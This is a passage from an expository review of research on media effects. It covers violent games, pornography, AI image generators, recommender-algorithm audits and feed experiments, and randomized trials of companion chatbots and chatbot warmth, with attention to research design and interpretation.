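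Researchers still disagree about studies that follow young people over time. David Lacko, Hana Machackova and David Smahel surveyed Czech adolescents every six months for two years, beginning at age 11, and compared each adolescent's play with their own usual level. They found little evidence that teenagers became more aggressive after playing violent games more than they usually did. Teng and Bushman reanalyzed the data and objected that the harm might have built up before the study began, and that the researchers had scored exposure badly.

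The original team replied in June 2026 with *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2026). They had first scored each teenager by the most violent of up to three games the teenager named. In the reply, they repeated the analysis using the sum and the average instead. Some results changed, but none of the versions consistently supported the General Aggression Model. Both teams found signs of selection, with more aggressive teenagers going on to choose more violent games.

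Lacko and colleagues also object, more basically, that the model doesn't specify how large its effects should be or how long they should take. In some analyses, teenagers who played more violent games than usual became slightly less aggressive. Teng and Bushman suggested that this was consistent with catharsis, an idea Bushman has long rejected. If a theory's supporters can accept a rise, a fall or no change in aggression, no result could count against it.

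Some cohort studies find long-run links between violent media and aggression. In *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*, boys whose parents said they had watched violent television as preschoolers reported more physical aggression 11 years later. Their aggression at fifteen can't have caused their viewing at four, but their parents' habits or their own temperament at four may well have.

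Poor exposure data weaken this whole field. Johannes (2022) points out that most studies of violent games do not measure play directly. Players' estimates of their playing time are probably about as unreliable as people's estimates of their time on phones and social media.

### Pornography and sexual aggression

Research on adult pornography has the same problems, and a more serious one with measurement. Experiments can't give participants a chance to commit sexual assault, so researchers have used questionnaires about attitudes or had participants aim mild punishments, such as noise and shocks, at a woman. Most evidence on actual behavior comes from surveys in which people report both their pornography use and what they have done to others.

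In 2016 Paul Wright, Robert Tokunaga and Ashley Kraus pooled 22 studies of this kind from seven countries. The average correlation between pornography use and sexual aggression was about 0.28, much higher than the figures for games. They found the link among men and women, in the United States and elsewhere. It was stronger for verbal aggression, such as pressuring someone into sex, than for physical force. The results also suggested that violent content might strengthen the link.

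By contrast, in a meta-analysis first published in 2020, Ferguson and Richard Hartley found no evidence that nonviolent pornography was linked to sexual aggression, and only a weak link for violent pornography. The evidence for long-term effects was especially poor. As with games, better-designed studies tended to find weaker links.

Selection probably explains part of the gap between the plain correlation and the adjusted figure, because adjustment removes some of its effect. Men who are impulsive, hostile to women or very interested in casual sex may watch more pornography and also commit more sexual aggression, whether or not one affects the other.

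We can work out how strong such a trait would have to be. If one trait correlated equally with pornography use and with sexual aggression, and nothing else connected them, that correlation would have to be

√0.28 ≈ 0.53

with each. That is a strong relationship for a single trait, though several weaker ones could add up to it. The equivalent for Prescott's 0.08 is only 0.28, so selection can explain the findings on games more easily. The pornography surveys have another source of correlation, which is that the same person answers both questions. Someone willing to admit to watching violent pornography may also be more willing to admit to an assault.

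Neil Malamuth and colleagues have found that the link between pornography use and sexual aggression is concentrated among men who already have other risk factors for aggression, such as hostility toward women. Pornography may make these men more likely to be sexually aggressive, or they may seek out more extreme material. Ferguson and Hartley conclude that the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. The question is hard to settle by experiment because an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers assign violent pornography for months to men at risk of committing assault.

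### What this implies for AI image generators

As of early December 2026, no published trial or cohort study appears to have tested whether making violent or sexual images with AI changes how people treat others offline. Any claim about such an effect therefore relies on research about other media.

For violent images, that research gives some reason to doubt a large average effect. Playing *Grand Theft Auto* should teach scripts better than looking at still pictures, because the player takes part in the violence for hours at a time, yet two months of play had no detectable effect on adults. Neither the trial nor the meta-analyses could rule out a small effect, or a larger one in a few vulnerable people. The evidence on sexual images is less conclusive, because the correlations are larger and the experiments are further from the behavior of concern. Research on pornography suggests that any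 risk would come mainly from violent sexual content.

People who use image generators write the requests themselves, so the images reflect what they already wanted to see. Selection effects should therefore be even stronger than they are for games, where a studio decides what happens on screen. If a study found that people who request violent images get into more fights, that would be weak evidence that the images caused the fights. But inventing a scene and refining it through twenty attempts is a more active kind of rehearsal than watching a film, and the theory of learned scripts predicts that active rehearsal has a stronger effect.

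Players of violent games move on to newer and gorier ones, but researchers haven't been able to tell from this whether the players become more violent. Critics may point to AI users whose requests become more extreme over the months, but this likewise doesn't show whether those users behave differently offline.

If a student uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate and sends it around the school, he has seriously harmed her, whether or not the software changed his character or formed a habit. The generator made the act easy, and anyone deciding whether to block such images can base the decision on that harm.

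For everything else, researchers would have an advantage over those who studied games, because they could use an image generator's logs to measure how violent each user's requests and pictures were.

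## Experiments and audits on recommender algorithms

Logs record what people saw, but not why they saw it. On YouTube, Facebook and X, a recommender (software that picks and orders what appears on the screen) chooses much of what people see, based on what they did before. Even perfect records therefore mix what people would have picked anyway with what the software led them to pick. Chatbots tuned to keep people talking raise the same problem, but researchers have studied it longer in recommenders.

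### How the feedback loop works

A recommender trained on engagement works roughly like this:

1. The software gathers a pool of videos or posts that it could show a user.
2. A statistical model, fitted to records of past behavior, estimates how likely the user is to click on each one, watch it to the end, like it or reply.
3. The software combines these estimates into a score and puts the highest scores at the top.
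4. It records what the user does, and the company fits the next version of the model to those records.

The loop runs from step 4 back to step 2. Suppose Carla enjoys cooking videos and political videos equally and clicks on one in ten of either. In her first week, the app by chance shows her 60 political videos and 40 cooking videos, so she clicks on six political videos and four cooking videos. A system that only counted clicks would rank politics higher and show her more of it. She would then click on more political videos the next week, which would seem to confirm the ranking. A system that divided clicks by the number of videos shown would get one in ten for both and keep the mix the same.

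Now suppose a month of political videos makes Carla more interested in politics, so she clicks on 12 of every 100 political videos and still clicks on 10 of every 100 cooking videos. Dividing clicks by videos shown no longer helps, because she now prefers politics. The model's estimate of her taste is correct, but no one can tell from the records that the app helped create that taste. This is habit formation for one kind of content instead of for the whole product.

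Counting clicks can also exaggerate a recommender's influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) cites click-based estimates that recommendations generate 10% to 30% of a site's activity and revenue. But a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway, so the recommendation may not have caused the visit to the hat's page.

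*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people tweets with more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24 SD) than a newest-first feed did. These tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD). The study measured reactions to tweets, so it doesn't show how readers later treated anyone.

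### Bots that copy real viewers

In an audit, researchers create automated accounts, have them watch videos according to a fixed rule, and record what the platform recommends. This shows what the system recommends but not how people respond, because a bot has no opinions to change and does not lose interest. Early audits also lacked a comparison with what people would watch without recommendations. A bot that follows every recommendation may end up watching extreme videos, but a person with the same history might have found more extreme ones on their own.

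Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, added that comparison. They started from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected by the company Nielsen between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 viewing histories, oversampling heavy viewers of far-right channels, and did the following for each one:

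1. Four bots watched the same 60 videos that the real viewer had watched, in order, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
2. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real viewer had watched.
3. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the first video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel.

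They then subtracted:

preference = partisanship of the real viewer's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have led to. The result was positive under all three rules. The gap was small for viewers of centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, whose own choices were less moderate than YouTube's recommendations.

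In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing history. Within about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos. The adjustment was even slower for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30.

This is good evidence that YouTube's algorithm, after its 2019 change, wasn't pushing most far-right viewers further to the right. But "preference" here means whatever remains after the subtraction. The real viewers chose videos while seeing YouTube's recommendations, perhaps after years of seeing earlier ones. If those recommendations had shaped their tastes, that influence would be part of what remains and would count as their own preference.

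Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people who watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more partisan videos than bots that watched the same videos and then followed recommendations. They conclude that such a burst is a sign that the person's taste has changed. It may be, but watching the burst could also have changed the person's taste, and the comparison with bots can't show whether it did.

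Other audits have reached less reassuring conclusions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to extreme content. The paper also describes evidence that videos become slightly more extreme as a bot follows recommendations. Audits can settle some of this disagreement by copying real viewers more closely, but they can't measure whether the videos change viewers' opinions.

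### Swapping the feed for real users

Researchers can test how an algorithm affects people by changing it for some of them at random. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both. They moved some users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, with the newest posts first. The study included about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works.

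Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one cut time spent by roughly a fifth. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, people who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American monthly user, while people on the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). The Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people on the chronological feed also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

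However, neither their polarization nor their other political attitudes detectably changed. The project relied on people's own reports of participation outside the platform, such as voting, which people tend to overstate. In *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary on this study and three related ones, Garcia (2023) wrote that the results show the limits of changing feeds to depolarize people. This conclusion is narrower than saying the algorithm never affected anyone's politics, and an experiment on X shows why the difference matters.

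For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X users in summer 2023 without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. The experiment therefore tested both turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and turning it off for people who were used to it.

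| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 SD higher | 0.06 SD lower (could be chance) |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 SD more conservative | No detectable change |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Following conservative activists | 0.18 SD more | No detectable change |

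Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The overall shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

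The algorithm raised use and changed content at the same time, so the experiment can't fully separate displacement from carry-over. But the algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer from news organizations, and opinions shifted in the direction the posts leaned. Extra time on X alone wouldn't turn anyone against Zelensky, so carry-over is the more likely explanation, although X may also have taken time from other sources of news.

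Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduces users to conservative activists, some users follow them, and those accounts then appear in the chronological feed as well. On a chronological feed, people who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Like the habit stock in the phone study, the list of followed accounts builds up with use and outlasts its cause.

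However, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The claim that the effect persists rests on different people, the long-term users of the algorithm who kept following much the same accounts when it was turned off. They may differ in ways that matter from the people who started on the chronological feed, who were older, better educated and more frequent users, and had actively chosen that feed. The researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits and got similar results, but they acknowledge that reweighting can't account for personality.

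### Changing what the feed contains

Liu and colleagues tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions, using a website they built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video, then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos. Two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched in the balanced version, compared with three in the slanted version. The researchers surveyed participants' opinions roughly a week before the viewing session and again immediately after it. They recruited 8,883 people across four experiments.

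Liberals with slanted recommendations chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher than liberals with balanced recommendations did. Among conservatives, slanted recommendations lowered that share by 12 points. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, because the slanted version offered a different mix of videos. With either version, people also picked videos on their own side 4 to 5 points more often than random picking would predict. For these choices, the recommendations and people's own tastes therefore had effects of similar size, measured in percentage points.

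Slanted recommendations also changed viewing time, but not always upward. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner. These are large changes, since the average session was 23 minutes.

The slanted version barely changed opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most of its effects were indistinguishable from zero, even though the experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions were in a single experiment on the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

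The first video had a larger effect. Moderates who began with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. This shows that the survey could detect persuasion when it occurred, which matters for interpreting the other results. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed the same, and the escalation made no detectable difference.

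Liu and colleagues tested videos on only two issues, and Americans have heard a great deal about both. Viewers might be easier to persuade on a subject they had never thought about.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to change participants' X feeds. A language model flagged posts that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment the extension moved these posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. The intervention lasted a week during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 people completed the study.

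Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The group with fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than its control group, and the group with more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first). Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility, which is less than one degree a year.

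The two effects are almost the same size, although the first group's exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% and the second group's rose by only 23%. If opinions responded in proportion to exposure, the first effect should have been about four times the second. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that ratio, but the mismatch is a reason to treat both effect sizes as rough.

The extension also asked people how they felt while scrolling. With fewer hostile posts, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4. In the survey after the experiment, neither emotion differed detectably between the groups. The effects may have faded within days, although the later survey asked about emotions differently.

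The effect on use differs between versions of the study. The 2024 text reports no significant change in visits, time on X, likes or reposts. In the version *Science* published in 2025, according to ScienceBlog, participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Either way, the content changed while the amount of use stayed about the same, so this is the closest the recommender research comes to a test of carry-over.

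### Where use and opinion moved together

Setting the experiments side by side shows how poorly a change in use predicts a change in opinion.

| Change to the feed | Length | Use or viewing | Political opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm off | 3 months | About a fifth less time | No detectable change |
| X, algorithm off | 7 weeks | Perhaps slightly lower | No detectable change |
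| X, algorithm on | 7 weeks | Higher | More conservative on issues |
| Imitation YouTube, slanted menu | 23 minutes | More one-sided choices | Little or no change |
| X, fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Little or no change | Warmer toward the other party |

Judged only by the column on use, the Facebook and Instagram swap would look like the most important change, and the removal of hostile posts on X would seem to have had no effect. The content people saw mattered more than the time they spent looking at it. The two experiments that clearly changed opinion gave people more or less of a particular kind of political content.

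Another YouTube experiment, which Liu and colleagues cite, followed more than 2,000 frequent users and looked at effects beyond viewing. Changing the recommendations led people to watch more news, while nudging the people themselves had no observable effect. The extra news did not detectably change how polarized they were, how accurate their beliefs were or how much they took part in politics.

Even the positive results concern opinions. The closest thing to an action, following an activist's account, happens inside the app.

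### Short exposure and long histories

Critics often complain that these experiments are too short. Liu and colleagues respond that persuasion experiments in the journal that published theirs exposed people to a median of 101 seconds of material and often changed opinions, so 23 minutes should be long enough. Their response addresses how quickly an effect can appear, but critics worry about one that builds up over years.

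A longer trial with a single survey at the end may not resolve this. To see why, suppose a feed shifts someone's opinion by a fixed amount each week, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift fades before the next week's shift.

| Weekly push | Share that fades each week | After 1 week | After 7 weeks | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 SD | 5% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.06 SD | 50% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

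The pushes and fading rates are invented, though the seven-week figure matches the result on X. Both feeds show the same effect at seven weeks, but one has reached its full effect and the other less than a third of its own. An extra survey after the first week would distinguish them.

Longer experiments are starting to appear. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 people across three platforms for six months around the 2024 election. The rankings reduced hostility between the parties on average, so this kind of effect can show up over months as well as days.

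A more serious problem for the Facebook and Instagram result is that participants had spent years on algorithmic feeds before the study began. If the algorithm had already shaped whom they followed and what they believed, three months without it might change little. The experiment on X supports that worry, since turning the algorithm off also had no political effect, while turning it on did. In one trial, paying people to leave Facebook altogether, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed, reduced political polarization.

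The right experiment depends on the decision. A regulator considering whether to make platforms offer existing users a chronological feed wants to know what happens when people switch the algorithm off, which the Facebook and Instagram study measures. The study can't show how the algorithm affects a teenager opening a first account.

### The emergency changes of 2020

During the study, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking to limit misinformation around the November 2020 election. The random assignment is still valid, because both groups went through the same election at the same time, but the algorithm that the study compared with a chronological feed may have shown less misinformation than usual.

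This probably made the two feeds more alike in some respects, such as the amount of inflammatory material, and so made an effect on attitudes harder to find. It may also help explain why people on the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content. This objection applies less to the drop in time on the platform, because people still spent much longer on the algorithmic feed even with the emergency changes in place. Those changes can't explain the null result on X, since that experiment took place in 2023.

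### Effects that spread between people

All of these experiments randomized individuals, so they measure what happens when one person's feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. Suppose an algorithm makes each user 2 points more hostile through what that user reads, and another 3 points more hostile through arguments with friends who also use it. Turning it off for one person removes only the first effect, because that person's friends still use it and are still hostile. The experiment would measure an effect of 2 points, but turning the algorithm off for everyone would reduce each user's hostility by 5.

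The same applies to the people who make the videos. If a recommender rewards outrage, some of them will produce more of it, and viewers in both groups will see the result. Liu and colleagues point out that nearly all research on YouTube, including their own, treats the supply of videos as fixed.

Spillovers can also affect estimates of use. Someone whose feed becomes duller may still open Facebook every evening because their friends are there. If the friends' feeds became duller too, the whole group might gradually leave, and time spent on Facebook would fall by more than an experiment on individuals could show.

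To capture these effects, researchers would have to randomize whole friend groups or schools, or compare places that a platform reached at different times, as studies of social media and hate crime have done.

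## Trials that give people a chatbot or take it away for weeks

Recommender experiments change what a product shows to people who already use it. Chatbot researchers can also change whether people use the product, by asking them to start or paying them to stop. Either way, the comparison group determines which effect the trial can detect. The table lists five chatbot trials and an older Facebook trial that became the model for studies that take a product away.

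| Trial | Length | Comparison | What a difference in offline behavior would reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, a companion app | 3 weeks | Word games for the same ten minutes a day | Carry-over, since both tasks take up the same time |
| Supportive chatbot for students | 2 weeks | A human texting partner, or a journal | Mostly carry-over, since each task takes little time |
| ChatGPT in nine versions | 4 weeks | The other versions | Carry-over from voice or topic, plus any change in time spent |
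| Chatbot with adjustable warmth | 4 weeks | Colder versions, or a single conversation | Carry-over from warmth, or the total effect of daily sessions |
| Break from AI assistants | 2 weeks | A one-day break | Total effect of access, for existing users |
| Break from Facebook | 4 weeks | Normal use | Total effect of access, for existing users |

In the trials that gave people a chatbot, participants used it only a little. The Replika group chatted for at least ten minutes on 6.6 days a week, or at least a bit over three hours in three weeks. People in the nine-version ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in four weeks. If each hour of chatting reduced time with friends by 15 minutes, the made-up rate used earlier, three hours would mean a loss of 45 minutes over the whole trial. No questionnaire would detect that, so these trials provide little evidence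 about displacement among people who chat for hours every night.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Princeton psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots from the start and end of each session, and Guingrich checked them all. Few chatbot studies verify so carefully that participants followed instructions.

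Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness (a 20-question scale) or social health (an 18-question scale covering friendships, family and belonging). The groups also reported similar effects of the daily task on their relationships. But with 155 people, a simple comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or larger. The ChatGPT break changed loneliness by 0.10 SD, and this trial would almost certainly have missed an effect that small.

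The groups did differ on one measure. After one week and after two, the Replika group scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now". The difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions don't mention other people. Someone could score high because Replika had made them want more company or because it had left them feeling alone, and they could satisfy the desire by opening Replika again.

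Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the chatbot group. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). The researchers propose that people who treat a chatbot as if it had a mind practice ways of relating that they carry over to other people. They call the finding a possible cause for concern, although those who saw Replika as more humanlike mostly described its impact as positive.

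People were not randomly assigned to see Replika as human, so random assignment doesn't support this part of the argument. The impact is also each person's own guess about cause and effect, and seeing Replika as humanlike did not predict the social health scores. Among the word-game players, those who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported a greater impact (0.33). Playing Wordle probably doesn't change how people treat their families, so part of the correlation may come from people who give high answers to most questions.

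Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had carried on using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group. By then, only 6 of the 65 Replika respondents were still using it, compared with 26 of 65 for the games. These figures rely on participants' recollections, and there are no logs to check them against.

The games are also a demanding comparison, since a new Wordle appears every day and takes a few minutes. The result shows that Replika was less habit-forming than a very successful puzzle, but it may still have been habit-forming. Testing that would require a third group that was given no task. If almost no one in that group started using Replika on their own, the 14 users out of 65 would be a real effect of the trial.

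Persistent use among new users mixes discovery with habit. Someone who had never tried Replika might keep using it because the first three weeks taught her that she likes it, even though they didn't make it any more valuable to her. Existing users already know what they are getting, so a persistence test on them is less affected by this problem.

### A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

In an experiment, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned first-year university students to text a highly supportive chatbot, text another student picked at random, or keep a journal (beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the start of their abstract). Students in the two texting groups had to send one meaningful message a day for 14 days.

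Only the students with a human partner became less lonely, according to a summary by the science writer Lila Metko. They also felt less isolated and had more positive moods. The chatbot did help with negative mood, which fell in both texting groups compared with the journal group.

That makes two weeks with a supportive chatbot look slightly better than a diary and clearly worse than a person. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the measured effect of a chatbot depends on what one assumes people would have done otherwise. A chatbot may lift a lonely student's mood a little if she would otherwise have spent the evening writing in a notebook, but it may keep her from starting a friendship if she would otherwise have texted someone from her course.

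Students paired with a human partner met them in person at the start of the study. Some of the drop in loneliness could come from that meeting, or from knowing that their partner was on the same campus and might turn up at lunch. A chatbot can't offer either, so the comparison is a fair test of which is better for students, but it is less useful for testing whether a chatbot's messages do less for people than the same messages from a person.

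Li told 404 Media that AI can ease negative feelings but "cannot replace humans to build connections". The experiment supports the first claim for two weeks of light use. It also shows that the chatbot didn't help participants build connections with other people. Whether it gets in the way of building them would depend on what heavier users stop doing.

The students could keep using their chat rooms for a week after the experiment ended, which allows a persistence test like the one for Replika. But the groups are hard to compare on this test because a human partner who writes first gives the other person a reason to come back.

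### Nine versions of ChatGPT and none without it

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran their trial alongside the analysis of ChatGPT conversations described earlier. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine conditions with about 109 people in each.

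Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show what having one does. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely and socializing slightly less than when they began. The same could have happened without a chatbot, because of the season or because people who sign up during a bad spell tend to recover.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, drew most attention for its findings on heavy users. It concluded that "extended daily interactions with AI chatbots can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". People who used ChatGPT more during the month were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people at the end of it. 404 Media's article on the student experiment also summarizes the trial this way.

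Fang and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025. Their main analysis now adjusts for people's starting scores, age and gender, but not for how much they used ChatGPT. Neither mode nor conversation topic had a significant effect on loneliness or socializing. People assigned personal conversations were a little less emotionally dependent (−0.09, p = 0.05). There are 16 comparisons (two for mode and two for topic, on each of four outcomes), so we would expect about one such result by chance. People who chose to use ChatGPT more still had worse outcomes, but this is a correlation.

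The change matters because the researchers randomized the kind of chatbot but let participants choose how much to use it. Adjusting for a choice people make after assignment can make the randomized groups no longer comparable.

Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Everyone starts the month with a loneliness score of 50. A third of people have a bad month for unrelated reasons, such as a breakup, and end at 60. Another third have an ordinary month and stay at 50, and the rest have a good month and end at 40. Suppose also that lonelier people use the chatbot more, and that the engaging voice version is slightly more tempting to use than the text version.

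| Kind of month | Loneliness at the end | Use, if assigned text | Use, if assigned the engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60 | Heavy | Heavy |
| Ordinary | 50 | Light | Heavy |
| Good | 40 | Light | Light |

Both groups average 50, so a plain comparison correctly shows no effect. Adjusting for use means comparing heavy users with heavy users and light users with light users. Heavy users average 60 with text and 55 with the engaging voice, and light users average 45 with text and 40 with the voice. At each level of use, people with the engaging voice are 5 points less lonely, and within each group, heavy users are 15 points lonelier than light users. An analyst who adjusted for use would wrongly conclude that an engaging voice protects people from loneliness and that heavy use causes it.

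Random assignment gave the two groups the same mix of people, but the heavy users in each group still differed. Everyone who used the text version heavily was having a bad month, whereas half the heavy users of the voice version were having an ordinary one. Any difference in how the two sets of heavy users fared could therefore come from the kind of month they were having rather than the version they used.

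Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't fix this, since everyone in the example started at 50. Analyzing the change in loneliness instead of the final score wouldn't either, because the people whose loneliness rose are the ones who used the chatbot more. (Adjusting for the starting score is still worth doing, since it deals with people who were lonely all along.)

The example is made up, and heavy use may well make some people lonelier, but the trial can't show that it does. Its participants also didn't use ChatGPT much. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. To estimate the effect of time spent, researchers would have to randomize the time, for example by assigning some people five minutes a day and others an hour.

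The trial tests whether changing a chatbot's voice or topic changes how people feel and how much they socialize. With about 327 people in each mode, it could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between two modes, and a smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. It found no such difference in loneliness or socializing, which is decent evidence that carry-over from these features is small at five minutes of use a day.

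### Turning up the warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth in measured amounts, as a drug trial varies the dose. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a list of numbers, *v*, that shifts the model toward seeking a relationship when they add it to the activations:

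new activations = old activations + *λ* × *v*

The multiplier *λ* (lambda) sets the dose. At +1 the model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and expresses interest in the relationship. At −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. Kirk and colleagues used five doses between −1 and +1 on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

An instruction such as "be warm" would have given the researchers less control, because a participant can talk a chatbot out of an instruction and its strength can't be adjusted in even steps. In a separate test with 297 people, the model's replies became more relationship-seeking in proportion to *λ* while staying about as coherent. The researchers also rated how relationship-seeking 100 commercial and open models were. The median model released in 2025 matched a *λ* of about 0.28, and models had been getting steadily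 more relationship-seeking since 2023.

The trials covered 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later. Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

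Kirk and colleagues tested whether a gap between liking and wanting develops over weeks. Liking is the pleasure people get from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but addiction research has found that people can crave a drug or a slot machine that no longer gives them much pleasure. The goodbye messages that kept people chatting without raising their enjoyment produced such a gap within a few minutes.

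The trial measured liking by asking people after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Boredom with the warm models explains only about half of the narrowing gap in ratings between warm and cold models. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 a session. People got used to both, so two chatbots that seem very different on the first day seem more alike after a month. This is a problem for companies that train models on people's first impressions. Helpfulness ratings stayed steady and did not depend on warmth.

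Other trials have also found that a chatbot's appeal wears off. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier one in which 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. Their attraction to it declined, and they confided in it less.

The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when conversations ended. People who used warm versions scored 6 points higher than those who used cold ones. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily sessions. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the model. By the end, those who had used warm versions were also more likely to say they intended to seek AI companionship in future.

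The evidence that warmth makes wanting grow is weaker than the evidence that it raises wanting in the first place. Sadness also rose among people with the coldest model, by about 1.3 points a week, compared with 2.5 for the warmest. (The weekly rise is 1.92 plus 0.61 times *λ*.) Most of the rise therefore came from something all the versions shared, perhaps a daily routine that was about to end. The part that depends on warmth is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

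Wanting, measured this way, is also not the same as habit formation. It consists of sadness that a conversation is over and plans to seek out more conversations, and people's plans often differ widely from what they do. A persistence test would count how often people returned to a companion chatbot after the assigned sessions ended. If the warm group returned more often but rated the conversations no higher, their behavior would show more wanting without more liking.

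Memory, one of the possible sources of habit mentioned earlier, made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. Four weeks may be too short for memory to matter much.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of warmth and fell beyond it. A trial with only two versions, one cold and one very warm, would have missed the peak and understated how appealing a warm chatbot can be. The peak's position is uncertain because the researchers fitted a flexible curve to only five doses, but the typical 2025 model, at 0.28, was already on the warm side of neutral.

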